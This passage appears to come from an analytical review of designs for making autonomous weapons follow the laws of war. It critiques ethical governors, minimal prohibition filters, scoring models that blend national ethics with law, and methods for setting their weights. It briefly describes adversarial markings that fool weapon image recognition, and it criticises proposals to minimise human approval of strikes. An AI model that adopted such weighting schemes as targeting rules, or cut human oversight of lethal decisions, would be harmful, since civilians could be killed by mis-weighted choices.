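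As with the governor, though, national judgment affects the legal tests, because people have to choose p and rate the harm. Zurek and colleagues observe that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but may disagree about whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They suggest calculating the ratings with a formula or training a model on people's ratings of possible results. If those people are all officers of one army, the machine will learn that army's standards, which will appear in its documentation as IHL.

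Zurek and colleagues regard these ratings as the key difficulty and allow for a commander to supply them. They also refer to separate experiments on some of the tests. The 2023 model is a framework that specifies no scenario or weapon. The researchers assume a working filter for distinction, though they expect filters that can tell military aircraft from civilian ones to arrive sooner than filters that can recognise a civilian who has joined the fighting. Current AI could produce a rating for almost any scene, which makes the model easier to build but doesn't settle whose ratings the machine should learn.

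### Encoding only the clear prohibitions

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian researchers, would leave proportionality out of the machine. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which contains only a short list of what not to hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. They contrast it with "maximally-just" systems, and consider the governor the most advanced prototype of these.

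People choose the target in the usual way. If the weapon's sensors then detect something protected that the planners didn't expect, the weapon follows a failsafe instruction instead of the order. The idea could apply to ordinary guided weapons as well as autonomous ones. Galliott and Scholz have in mind cases such as a missile that hit a Red Cross facility, and a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing it.

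MinAI avoids the dispute over p because it never compares harm with advantage. It also can't order an attack, so its mistakes are less dangerous than those of a system that can. If it misses a red crescent, the strike goes ahead as it would have without MinAI, and if it detects one that isn't there, the attacker wastes a missile. But an aborted missile still has to land somewhere, so the failsafe instruction needs as much care as the prohibition.

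However, MinAI protects very few people. If an ambulance unexpectedly joined the convoy, the missile would turn away. The apartment block and the taxi carry no emblem, so MinAI would not protect the people inside them. The hospital is on the map and the planners have already considered it, so its presence would not stop the strike either. If the planners had ordered the large bomb, MinAI would not prevent its use. A state that relied on MinAI alone would still need commanders to make every judgment about proportionality and precautions.

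One objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their lorries. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a violation of IHL, known as perfidy, and that it is easy to detect. The attacker can check with the Red Cross whether a marked site is genuine, and surveillance can pick up emblems that suddenly appear. MinAI also responds only to unexpected emblems, so once planners have established that a marked building is really an ammunition store, they can order the strike and take responsibility for it. This answer works well for buildings but is weaker for a moving convoy, where an emblem painted on that morning could get the vehicles through before anyone has checked. That problem is as old as the emblem, and better AI can't remove it. The trick would spare the enemy a few strikes, but it would endanger genuine ambulances later, when pilots stopped trusting the sign.

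A subtler trick is to fool the image recognition. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to a stop sign, and software classified it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. Another team repeated the test with detectors, which first have to find the sign in a whole scene, and the detectors were never fooled. In *AI in Weapons*, the conference version of their proposal, Scholz and Galliott argue that the first team made the attack too easy by cropping the pictures by hand. The second result is reassuring about that attack, but an enemy with a captured missile could design markings against its actual detector. This objection is somewhat weaker now because recognition has become more robust since 2018.

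Galliott and Scholz also propose publishing the code and the training images, so that researchers could find weaknesses and poorer states could adopt the system cheaply. They report no tests of their own, but MinAI is the easiest of these designs to justify because nearly every state already accepts the few rules it contains. National values hardly affect the design, except in deciding which sites go on the list.

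### Checking the mission before launch

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), a group that includes researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, apply their constraints earlier. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* describes a mission as a chart of goals, each with up to three exits. The vehicle takes one exit if it succeeds, another if it fails permanently, and the third if it detects that continuing would breach a constraint. For the drone, the goal "attack the convoy" could have a constraint exit leading to "consult the commander".

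The chart uses the terms of an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines goals, vehicles and constraints and how they relate. Before launch, software checks that the vehicle can carry out each goal and that no path through the chart ends in a breach. National rules are easy to include because the charts can express rules of engagement. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission's planners have already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

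This group has more practical experience than the others. Its earlier work on robot control included sea trials with two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, but those trials don't show that a robot can obey the law of war. The pre-launch proof assumes that the vehicle will recognise an imminent breach, so a drone that mistook the hospital for a warehouse would bomb it while following a valid chart.

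### The argument from undecidability

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that some moral decisions are beyond any algorithm, even one with all the facts. In their military example, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars, causing whole convoys to crash. A drone lands on a suspicious vehicle and reads the autopilot's program. It must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. A right answer exists, because the program either is malicious or isn't, but no algorithm can find it in every case.

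The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program A always answered this correctly, someone could write another program, A′, which takes the code of any program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when its input is its own code. A′ then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When A′ is given its own code, it does the opposite of what A predicted, so A's answer is wrong in either case and A can't exist.

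An autopilot could run some program B for as many steps as its input is long, and crash the car if B stops within that time. Some input will then cause a crash if and only if B eventually stops. A drone that could always tell whether an autopilot was malicious could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but it poses only a limited problem for autonomous weapons. It concerns a method that works for every possible program, and Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare or artificial. The drone over the convoy doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. The governor applies a fixed list of logical rules to a finite list of facts, and the model of Zurek and colleagues can compare a handful of options, so the legal checks themselves will finish. Englert and colleagues also do not claim that a human inspector would do better.

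Engineers can avoid the remaining danger by restricting what they build. Brutzman and colleagues stopped using the programming language Prolog for their checks because it was potentially undecidable, and they allow loops in a mission only with a time limit. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that suppliers deliver a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A ministry that refused all software without such a proof would reject some good programs, but it would not have to solve the halting problem. Current AI makes such proofs much easier to write. But a proof can't show that the specification is right. Software could provably implement the governor's grid, or a proportionality formula with the inequality reversed.

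Englert and colleagues also fear that governments will misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable exception". This would be a poor excuse, because a state doesn't have to let a weapon make decisions that no algorithm can make reliably, and the drone can hold fire when a check doesn't finish in time.

### Orders that a machine can execute

The newest proposal leaves the hardest legal judgments to people and focuses on making the machine follow them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) describes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture for AI agents of all kinds, with a part on defence. A register ties each system to a legally responsible person or body. The system's rules of engagement and mission plan become "smart legal instruments", in which each paragraph of an ordinary written order can have a matching clause that a computer can run.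 Before each significant act, a component called the legal interlock checks the act against these clauses and then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a named person.

Their worked example is a fictional mountain search-and-rescue mission, apparently unarmed, that tests control without a radio link. Before launch, the drone receives four clauses, which a dedicated chip applies to each manoeuvre. When the link drops, the chip still blocks manoeuvres outside the plan, and the drone's authority lapses at limits the planners set. Two further clauses run on a central system, which checks the drone's records once contact returns. An order to stop can't reach the drone until then, so an armed drone would need limits tight enough to allow for a hospital convoy that arrives after the link is lost.

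Two features address problems the older designs leave open. The instruments can refer to the legislation in force at the moment of each act, which would help a state such as Finland, whose duties on mines changed overnight, but a disconnected drone has only the version it took off with. The architecture also records who approved each order and which version applied. This makes it easier to tell a legal duty from a minister's preference, provided the drafters label each clause honestly.

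Blycha and colleagues leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. AI may inform those judgments but not make them. This avoids having to agree on p, but for a drone out of contact, the commander must make the judgment before launch, about a convoy nobody has seen yet. Blycha and colleagues also warn that badly drafted instruments can do more harm than good. They have left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their simulations comparing the architecture with existing controls are still running, and no results have been published.

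The proposal also covers allies with different values. Suppose two states operate the drone together, and one forbids any attack near a hospital while the other permits the missile. Each state's restrictions, known as national caveats, go into a shared contract, and the interlocks on both sides apply them. The drone then holds fire, because either state can block an attack. With enough allies and caveats, it might never fire. A filter can't solve this problem because it can't distinguish an ally's deepest commitment from a minor preference.

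## Scoring models that add national ethics to the law

A score can give a deep commitment more weight than a minor preference, but the law then becomes one of the weighted items too.

In *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2025) present a model that combines a score for national ethics with a score for the law, using a single number to set the balance between them. The researchers, who work on AI at Chung-Ang University in South Korea, designed the model for AI that flies fighter aircraft, with a grant from the South Korean government. They presented it in November 2025 at InCIT, an information technology conference in Phuket.

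### How the model builds its score

The national side starts with four functions, each of which rates how well an AI system satisfies one set of principles.

| Function | Principles it rates | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Responsibility, fairness, traceability, reliability, governability | Defense Department's AI principles |
| European Union | Human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability, transparency | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI |
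| South Korea | Human dignity, controllability, safety, responsibility, explicability | A study by a defence research institute |
| China | National security, social stability, centralised control | National AI norms of 2021 |

A further set of weights merges the four ratings into one national score, N. The legal score, L, comes from a function with five terms: military necessity, proportionality, distinction, unnecessary suffering and honour. A tactical factor, T, combines four weighted features of the situation: how well the pilot understands it, how urgent it is, how likely the aircraft is to survive, and how compatible the action is with the coalition. The model then multiplies both scores by T and blends the results:

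- National component: Ef1 = N × T
- Legal component: Ef2 = L × T
- Total: Ef = δ × Ef1 + (1 − δ) × Ef2

Kim and colleagues call δ the "national weighting factor", so it presumably multiplies the national component, while the law is weighted by 1 − δ. The score would then depend only on national ethics at δ = 1 and only on the law at δ = 0.

The national score has a weak basis. The EU guidelines were written with civilian AI in mind, and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. The South Korean principles are one institute's proposal, because the country is still developing its national framework. China has not published ethical principles for military AI, so Kim and colleagues assume that its armed forces follow the norms of 2021. Those norms also include human well-being, fairness and privacy, which the Chinese function leaves out.

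Another problem with merging the four functions is that N no longer represents any one nation's ethics. With equal weights, a South Korean aircraft would take a quarter of its national score from Chinese principles, including centralised control. A state could set the other three weights to zero, but many of the principles would still describe the machine rather than the attack. Traceability, for example, means that engineers can reconstruct how a system reached its output, which does not help in choosing between the bomb and the missile.

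The legal function closely resembles the list of principles in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. The function has no separate term for precautions, the duty that decides between the bomb and the missile when both are proportionate. The legal score also depends heavily on how the function combines its five terms. If it adds them with equal weights of 0.2, an attack that scores 0 for distinction, because its target is civilian, and 0.9 for everything else gets 0.72. A lawful attack that scores 0.7 on all five gets 0.70, slightly less than the unlawful one. If the function multiplied the terms, a zero for distinction would make the whole legal score zero, which is much closer to how the law works.

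### What the simulation found

Kim and colleagues ran the model on 38 scenarios, ranging from an emergency request for air support to an enemy's gesture of surrender. They generated 100 sets of parameter values for each of the two components. They drew 1,000 tactical situations from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and tried seven values of δ. They examined how high the scores were and how much they varied.

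National scores were high and steady for carrying emergency supplies to the front and for choosing a route home after a mechanical failure. They were lower for escorting a threatened civilian aircraft and for recognising a surrender, which Kim and colleagues attribute to small weights on survivability and coalition compatibility. Legal scores were steady for a pre-emptive strike on a command centre and for responding to a chemical or biological weapon. They varied a lot for a friendly fire incident and cases such as fighting unidentified hostile drones.

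In most scenarios the combined score varied less than either component. It varied least when δ was close to 0.5, which Kim and colleagues describe as the optimal balance between national ethics and the law.

They did not compare any of these scores with the judgment of a lawyer, a pilot or anyone else. The simulation shows how the formula responds to randomly generated inputs. It also rates whole scenarios, such as "limited airstrike in a civilian-populated area", not the options within them, so it does not choose between striking, waiting and flying home.

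### Why the middle is the steadiest

The result about δ would appear whatever the two scores measured. Suppose both have the same standard deviation, σ, and their correlation is ρ. The variance of the blend is then

σ² × [1 − 2δ(1 − δ)(1 − ρ)]

The product δ(1 − δ) is largest at δ = 0.5, so the variance is smallest there unless the two scores are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). When one score happens to be high, the other is often lower, so the average varies less than either, which is also why investors hold shares in more than one company.

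An engineer could replace the national score with random numbers of the same spread and still find that 0.5 is the steadiest weight, so this steadiness doesn't show that a weapon should base half its decisions on national ethics.

When the two scores have different spreads, the δ that minimises variance gives more weight to the score that varies less. If the scores are uncorrelated and the national one has half the standard deviation of the legal one, the variance is lowest at δ = 0.8. If a state's principles are so vague that every action gets the same national score, the variance is lowest at δ = 1, which ignores the law. Choosing δ for stability would therefore give the most weight to ethics codes that don't distinguish one action from another.

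Kim and colleagues are right to look for cases where a slight change in a sensor reading flips a weapon's judgment. A weapon like that is dangerous, and engineers should want to know about the flaw before anyone launches the weapon. But a formula can be stable and still wrong, so its stability doesn't show how much weight a state's values deserve against the law.

### An unlawful action can win

Suppose the drone has two options. Action A fits the state's values very well but is legally doubtful, as the large bomb might be for a state that puts its own troops first. It scores 0.9 on national ethics and 0.3 on law. Action B is lawful but fits those values less well, and scores 0.5 on national ethics and 0.6 on law. We can leave out the tactical factor if it is the same for both, since it doesn't affect which action scores higher.

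| National weight δ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.575 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.525 | A |

A's total is 0.3 + 0.6δ and B's is 0.6 − 0.1δ. The totals are equal at δ = 3/7, or about 0.43, and A's is higher at any larger weight. At the balance Kim and colleagues found optimal, the model therefore selects A, even though its legal score is half of B's.

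Lowering δ makes such results rarer but doesn't rule them out. At δ = 0.1, an action that scores 1 on national ethics and 0.45 on law narrowly beats one that scores 0.05 on national ethics and 0.55 on law.

A rule that no action may score below 0.5 on law would exclude A, and the drone would choose B whatever the value of δ. The weight would then affect only the choice between options that meet the minimum. This is the constraint design of the ethical governor with a score added at the end. The minimum would have to apply to each legal principle separately, because an attack on a civilian target could otherwise pass with a total of 0.72.

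### Survivability inside the legal score

The tactical factor cancels out only when it is the same for every option. It often differs, because flying low or waiting for a clearer view changes the aircraft's chance of survival.

The low pass over the convoy is safer for civilians than the high pass but riskier for the drone. If the low pass has a legal score of 0.8 and a tactical factor of 0.6, its legal component is their product, 0.48. If the high pass has a legal score of 0.7 and a tactical factor of 0.8, its legal component is 0.56. The high pass would get the better legal rating despite being more dangerous for civilians, because it is safer for the drone.

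IHL takes danger to a pilot into account only for precautions, the one duty the legal function doesn't list. A precaution may not be feasible if it would almost certainly get the pilot killed. Neither danger to the aircraft nor coalition compatibility can turn a civilian into a combatant, yet the factor multiplies the distinction term along with the rest.

The factor also makes scores hard to interpret. The tactical variables averaged 0.5 in the simulation, so if their weights add up to 1, a strike that fully satisfied every legal principle would typically get a legal component of only about 0.5. A legal minimum therefore has to apply to L before multiplication by T, or a lawful strike could fail just because the pilot is in a difficult position.

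### Which decisions could run without people?

Kim and colleagues sort the scenarios into three groups by the weights involved and how much the scores vary. They consider autonomous decisions suitable in the stable group and write that "human-in-the-loop can be minimized". Borderline cases need coordination between allies, because the result depends on which nation's principles weigh most. In the unstable group, people must intervene.

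| Group | Some of the scenarios in it |
|---|---|
| Stable | Limited airstrike in a civilian-populated area; response to a chemical or biological weapon; decision to shut down an AI weapon |
| Borderline | Retaliation for an attack on a civilian facility; protection of civilian aircraft; close-range dogfight |
| Unstable | Route home after a mechanical failure; medical evacuation under fire; use of an untested AI weapon |

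Under this scheme, an aircraft with a faulty engine would need a person to approve its route home, but an aircraft about to bomb a populated area might not need approval. That is nearly the opposite of what most commanders would want. The groups don't reflect how many people could die if the machine is wrong. A mistaken route home is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

Scores in the stable group are said to be stable because the national standards agree about these cases. For airstrikes in populated areas, the best evidence suggests otherwise, because the academics and officers whom De Wijze and colleagues questioned disagreed widely. A function that rates fairness and traceability would miss that disagreement because it has no term for how many deaths are acceptable. A score may also be stable but low, which would give a consistent reason not to attack.

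The groups don't fit the reported results very well either. The stable group includes escorting a threatened civilian aircraft, even though its legal scores were among the most variable, while the unstable group includes the pre-emptive strike on a command centre, whose legal scores were steady. Four scenarios appear in no group, including friendly fire and the recognition of a surrender. A pilot would especially need guidance on surrender, because IHL forbids attacking someone who is surrendering.

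Kim and colleagues don't present the model as ready for use. They want safeguards, such as postponing a decision when the scores are unstable. They also suggest that later versions could adjust their priorities through fixed rules or reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning would require a new legal review each time the balance between national ethics and the law shifted.

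A ministry could make better use of the same calculations by varying δ and the other weights before a mission to see where the preferred option changes. It should discuss those cases with its lawyers and allies. Where the preferred option stays the same, that option would still need to pass the legal check.

### The Metric of Evil

The US Army had paid for a simpler scoring model about fifteen years earlier. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe this model, the Metric of Evil, which a team including Reed developed at the University of Alabama in Huntsville from an idea by Gregory Tackett. The tool compares two courses of action to show a commander which is the lesser evil, where "evil" means harm that someone intends or could anticipate. It was a planning aid, although Reed and Jones saw it as a step towards robots that make such judgments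 themselves.

The user estimates 27 consequences of each action, such as civilians killed, cultural buildings destroyed and treaties violated. The user also states how confident each estimate is and whether the harm is intended. In outline, the evil of an action is

E = Σ wᵢ × Iᵢ × nᵢᴰ

where nᵢ is the amount of one kind of harm, wᵢ is its weight and Iᵢ depends on intention. The exponent D controls how much additional harm matters. At D = 1, a hundred deaths are a hundred times as bad as one, and at D = 0.5 they are only ten times as bad.

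To set these weights, the team asked 35 people to judge historical events. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or civilian employees, and fifteen were clergy or academics from outside the military. Each received two of four case studies and rated which side's actions were more evil, for example the United States' or the Taliban's in Afghanistan. They also compared sides from different conflicts, such as the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs and the Americans in Afghanistan. The team then adjusted the weights so that the metric matched the experts' judgments as often as possible. It did this once with every consequence required to have some weight and once with weights of zero allowed.

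| Consequence | Weight if all must count | Weight if some may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 30% | 90% |
| Civilians wounded | 8% | 0% |
| Civilians captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Friendly soldiers killed | 2% | 0% |
| Enemy soldiers captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| Violations of international law and treaties | 8% | 0% |
| National promises broken | 4% | 0% |
| All other consequences | 45% | 0% |

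The second set, which gives the law no weight, matched the experts better. The experts may still have considered the law important. Atrocities that kill many civilians usually break the law too, so four historical cases aren't enough to tell whether the experts were responding to the deaths or the illegality. A model can therefore match people's judgments of past wars and still be useless for judging an unlawful attack that kills nobody, such as one that uses a banned weapon on empty ground.

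The best fit also put D at 0.5. On the illustrative figures for the convoy, the bomb's six civilian deaths would then count only about 2.4 times as much as the missile's one. Under both sets of weights, the drone would still hold fire if we count only deaths and treat them all as foreseen but not intended. Few defence ministries would accept either set, because the first starts each civilian death at fifteen times the weight of a friendly soldier's and the second gives the soldiers' deaths no weight.

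Reed and Jones acknowledge that the tool can rate one action as less evil than another when both are wrong. They also acknowledge that it reflects one baseline morality, because the team built it to support American operations, and that its results come without reasons. Some of the experts had replaced the official definition of evil with their own. Experience with a hospital staffing tool suggested that users would treat a simple red or green display as certain. The developers declined to call the metric fit for practical use.

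### The Relative Ethical Violation model

Reed and a larger team then tried scoring principles in place of consequences. Their Relative Ethical Violation model, which Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) describe in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, also compares two courses of action. It rates how far each one violates a principle, multiplies the difference by the principle's weight and adds up the results:

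ΔV = Σ (violation by B − violation by A) × weight

A positive total means that B is the worse violation, so the model should recommend A. The published rule instead recommends B. This is presumably a slip, like the reversed inequality in Zurek and colleagues' proportionality formula, but software that followed the rule would always recommend the wrong option.

The team looked for principles in medical ethics, just war theory, an American guide to the law of armed conflict, and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties. It gave the two military sources double weight. Four principles scored high enough to keep: sparing civilians, necessity, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. The team dropped fidelity, the duty to keep promises, which appeared only in Ross's list, although a state's treaty obligations depend on it.

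Two of the four have the same names as legal principles but different meanings. "Necessity" here includes having tried peaceful solutions first, which belongs to the law on starting wars. "Proportionality" here compares the damage an action does with the damage the enemy's aggression did, whereas in IHL it compares civilian harm with military advantage.

One of the survey's scenarios, loosely based on the dispute over Kashmir, shows the difference. Enemy troops have seized a border village. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian and 65 combatant casualties. An air strike on a base across the border would cause about 5,000 combatant casualties and none among civilians, who have already left. The model classes the air strike, not the ground assault, as the violation of proportionality. Under IHL, damage to the landmarks and utilities near the base would matter, but casualties among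 enemy soldiers would not count as civilian harm.

Reed and colleagues wrote six such scenarios, one for each pair of principles, so that every choice violated one principle or the other. They named the countries after colours so that loyalties would not influence the answers. In an online survey, 141 people rated which action was ethically preferable, or said that neither was. Of the respondents, 51 had military expertise, 35 had expertise in the humanities or a related field, and 55 had neither. The team tried 625 combinations of weights, refined the best one, and compared the answers it produced with those of randomly chosen halves of the experts.

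The fitted weights were 1.00 for sparing civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for the prospect of success. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each rater gave the same answer as an expert, calculated from the reported agreement scores.

| Rater | Same answer as an expert |
|---|---|
| Model with fitted weights | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, recalibrated | 38% |
| Military experts | 38% |
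| Humanities experts | 37% |
| People with neither expertise | 37% |
| Random answers | 36% |
| Model that counts only civilians | 31% |
| Model with equal weights | 18% |

Reed and colleagues conclude that their model reproduces expert judgment better than the experts do. But the experts agreed with each other barely more often than with random answers. A model that gives one fixed answer per scenario has an easy advantage over such a divided group, because that answer can be the most popular one. If 60 per cent of experts prefer one action and 40 per cent the other, a model that picks the first agrees with 60 per cent of them, while the average expert agrees with only 52 per cent. The team also tested the model on the same six scenarios they had used to set its weights, so its performance on new scenarios is unknown.

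Equal weights did worst because of how the team designed the scenarios. Each action violates one principle, so with equal weights the violations cancel and the model always outputs "neither", which few experts chose. This result is not evidence that a weapon with equal weights would behave badly in general.

Because of the same design, the survey supports a ranking of the principles but not the numbers that a weighted sum needs. If the model records each violation as present or absent, only the order of the weights affects its answers to the survey questions. Weights of 1.00, 0.80, 0.40 and 0 would match the experts just as well as the published ones. But the two sets give different answers in a kind of case the survey never asked about, where one action harms civilians and the other violates both necessity and proportionality. With the published weights, harming civilians is worse, by 1.00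 to 0.90. With the alternative weights, the other action is worse, by 1.20 to 1.00.

Reed and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable action, and they doubt that one set of weights suits every situation. The usual methods of decision analysis avoid part of this problem by relying on a person. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) explains that this person either states preferences in advance or chooses from a shortlist of the best options. No one can choose from a shortlist once a drone has lost its radio link, so its weights have to be right before takeoff.

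## What could justify a weight?

A small change in a weight can change what a drone does. In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues' model, raising the weight of national ethics from 40 to 45 per cent makes the drone choose the legally doubtful action. A ministry that picked either figure would need a better reason than steadier scores.

### Asking experts to compare principles

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns experts' comparisons into weights. Experts compare criteria two at a time and rate how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance).

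Suppose an officer compares three principles for military AI. The officer thinks human dignity is three times as important as controllability and five times as important as safety. The officer also thinks controllability is twice as important as safety. Each cell below shows how many times as important the row's principle is as the column's.

| | Human dignity | Controllability | Safety | Weight |
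|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Controllability | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Safety | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

To get the weights, we multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide it by the sum of the three roots. For human dignity that is the cube root of 15, about 2.47, divided by 3.80. (Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.)

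The method also tests whether the answers fit together. If dignity is three times as important as controllability, and controllability is twice as important as safety, dignity should be six times as important as safety. The officer said five. Saaty's consistency ratio is 0 for perfectly consistent answers, and he accepted ratios up to 0.1. The officer's ratio is about 0.003.

Armed forces use AHP for ordinary purchasing questions. Moon, Shin and colleagues used it in *Efficacy analysis for the Radar-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Scientific Guard System* to compare a radar-based guard system with the existing one. Experts can give useful weights for such a comparison because the criteria serve a known purpose, and the army can later check whether the new system catches more intruders.

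According to Kim and colleagues, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) used AHP to rank ethical principles for military AI. They object that a fixed ranking can't adapt to changing conditions in combat. Another problem is that KIDA's five principles, which their model uses for South Korea, don't include compliance with IHL, so ranking them wouldn't establish how much any of them should count against a legal duty. A ministry might still use such a ranking to justify spending more on testing controls than on explaining outputs.

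The weights also depend on which principles are on the list. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reports seven principles in the South Korean government's general AI principles of August 2026. They include privacy and fairness, which KIDA's five principles lack, but omit KIDA's controllability. AHP weights add up to 1, so adding a principle takes weight from the others.

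A ministry could instead ask experts to compare national values with the law directly. If they rated the law 9 times as important, the highest answer on Saaty's scale, the law would get a weight of 0.9 and national values 0.1. At those weights, an action with a lower legal score can still be chosen, as the earlier calculations showed. An expert who believes that the law always comes first cannot express this on the scale.

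AHP in its original form can also make the choice depend on irrelevant options. Suppose national values and the law have equal weights, the large bomb is four times as good as the small missile by the state's values, and the missile is three times as good as the bomb by the law. The options' scores on each criterion must add up to 1, so the bomb gets 0.8 and 0.25. Its average of 0.525 beats the missile's 0.475. If the drone also carries a second, identical bomb, three options share the scores. Each bomb then averages 0.322 and the missile 0.356, so the drone fires the missile. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed out this kind of reversal in 1983. Later versions of AHP avoid this case by measuring each option against the best one.

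This leaves a record of the experts' views and a check that those views are consistent. An officer who always weighs one soldier the same as five civilians would pass that check.

### Learning weights from settled cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to put a number on a principle. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit infer the weights from such judgments. They start from a common philosophical view in which facts count for or against an action, each with some weight. An action is obligatory if the reasons for it weigh more, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional if the two sides are equal. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best solutions found so far, searches for weights that give the right verdict in cases where people already know it. The program then applies those weights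 to new cases.

This is a better foundation than asking for numbers, but it needs cases that experts agree on, and in targeting those are the extreme ones. Suppose every expert agrees that a strike certain to stop the convoy may kill one civilian but not fifty. Any V from 1 to just under 50 fits both verdicts. The missile is proportionate only if V is at least about 1.4, and the bomb only if V is at least about 6.3, so the training cases can't show whether either is proportionate. Adding disputed cases would narrow the range, but it would require taking a side in those disputes.

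The simple scales also fit IHL badly. They make an attack optional only when the reasons for and against it balance exactly, whereas the targeting rules make every lawful attack optional.

### Weighting by how much scores vary

In July 2025 Taylan Akay, Harrison Tolley and Hussein Abbass, of the University of New South Wales, proposed taking the weights from data. Their paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, is about commanders who test plans in so many simulations that a person can't judge every ethical choice. People design the ethical measures beforehand and choose between a few final options afterwards, but software has to weigh the measures during the simulations.

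The main tool is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each ethical measure, the software calculates how much the scores vary under each alternative and turns these variances into shares, pᵢ, that add up to 1. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and each measure's weight is its entropy divided by the total for all measures.

In the worked example, an autonomous weapon faces an approaching armoured column, and the simulation compares two scenarios for using it. For force protection, the variances are 7.0 and 2.5, which give shares of 0.74 and 0.26 and an entropy of 0.83. For proportionality, they are 1.0 and 4.0, which give shares of 0.2 and 0.8 and an entropy of 0.72. The weights are therefore 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality. The paper also tests two other formulas. One gives a measure more weight the further its shares are from an expert's prior estimate,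 and the other combines the entropies of all the measures.

| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Combined entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 is the better place to use the weapon under two of the formulas and the worse under the expert one. All the formulas use the same averages: 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in scenario 2. Scenario 1 has the higher total whenever the weight on force protection is above 6/13, or about 0.46.

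None of the formulas measures moral importance. The expert estimated shares of 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality, and the simulation found 0.2 and 0.8. If the two had matched exactly, one formula would have given proportionality a weight of zero. The formula that combines entropies always gives two measures 0.50 each, because it assigns both the same figure, the sum of their entropies minus 1. The entropy formula contradicts the paper's premise that a measure deserves less weight when its variance is similar for every course of action. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the formula gives such a measure the most weight.

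Akay and colleagues argue, as an example, that casualties should count for less if they stay high in every scenario. They are partly right, because casualties can't help anyone choose between plans that all kill exactly 100 civilians. But any weight on casualties would leave the ranking of those plans the same, so no adjustment is needed. If one plan kills 100 people and another 97, a lower weight reduces the credit for saving three lives, and the only reason is that many others die either way.

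They accept that this kind of importance differs from the subjective kind. They reply that the commander has already approved the measures, and that the range of each measure reflects how much it matters. But then the commander has done the moral weighing, and a further weight based on variance can only distort it. They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could run its own simulations and derive the weights before deciding whether to fire. The weight it gave proportionality would then depend on which situations it happened to simulate.

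Variance is useful for deciding where to test next. If a plan's effects on civilians differ widely from one simulation to another, someone should find out why.

### Doubt about which morality is right

A minister who can't decide between moral views might want to give each some influence. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method for this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The minister assigns each view a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For each act, the minister multiplies the act's value under each view by the credence in that view, then adds the results to get the act's expected choiceworthiness. The minister should choose the act with the highest total.

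Suppose the minister has a credence of 0.6 in the Equal view, on which a civilian's death counts as much as a soldier's, and 0.4 in the Triple view, on which killing a civilian is three times as bad as failing to save a soldier. The table gives losses in soldiers' lives, so the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

| Option | Loss on the Equal view | Loss on the Triple view | Expected loss |
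|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 6.1 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| Small missile | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Hold fire | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The minister thinks the missile is probably the right choice but should still hold fire, because the missile is only slightly better if the Equal view is true and much worse if the Triple view is true. People often reason this way about physical risks, and it is sensible here too, provided the two columns use the same unit.

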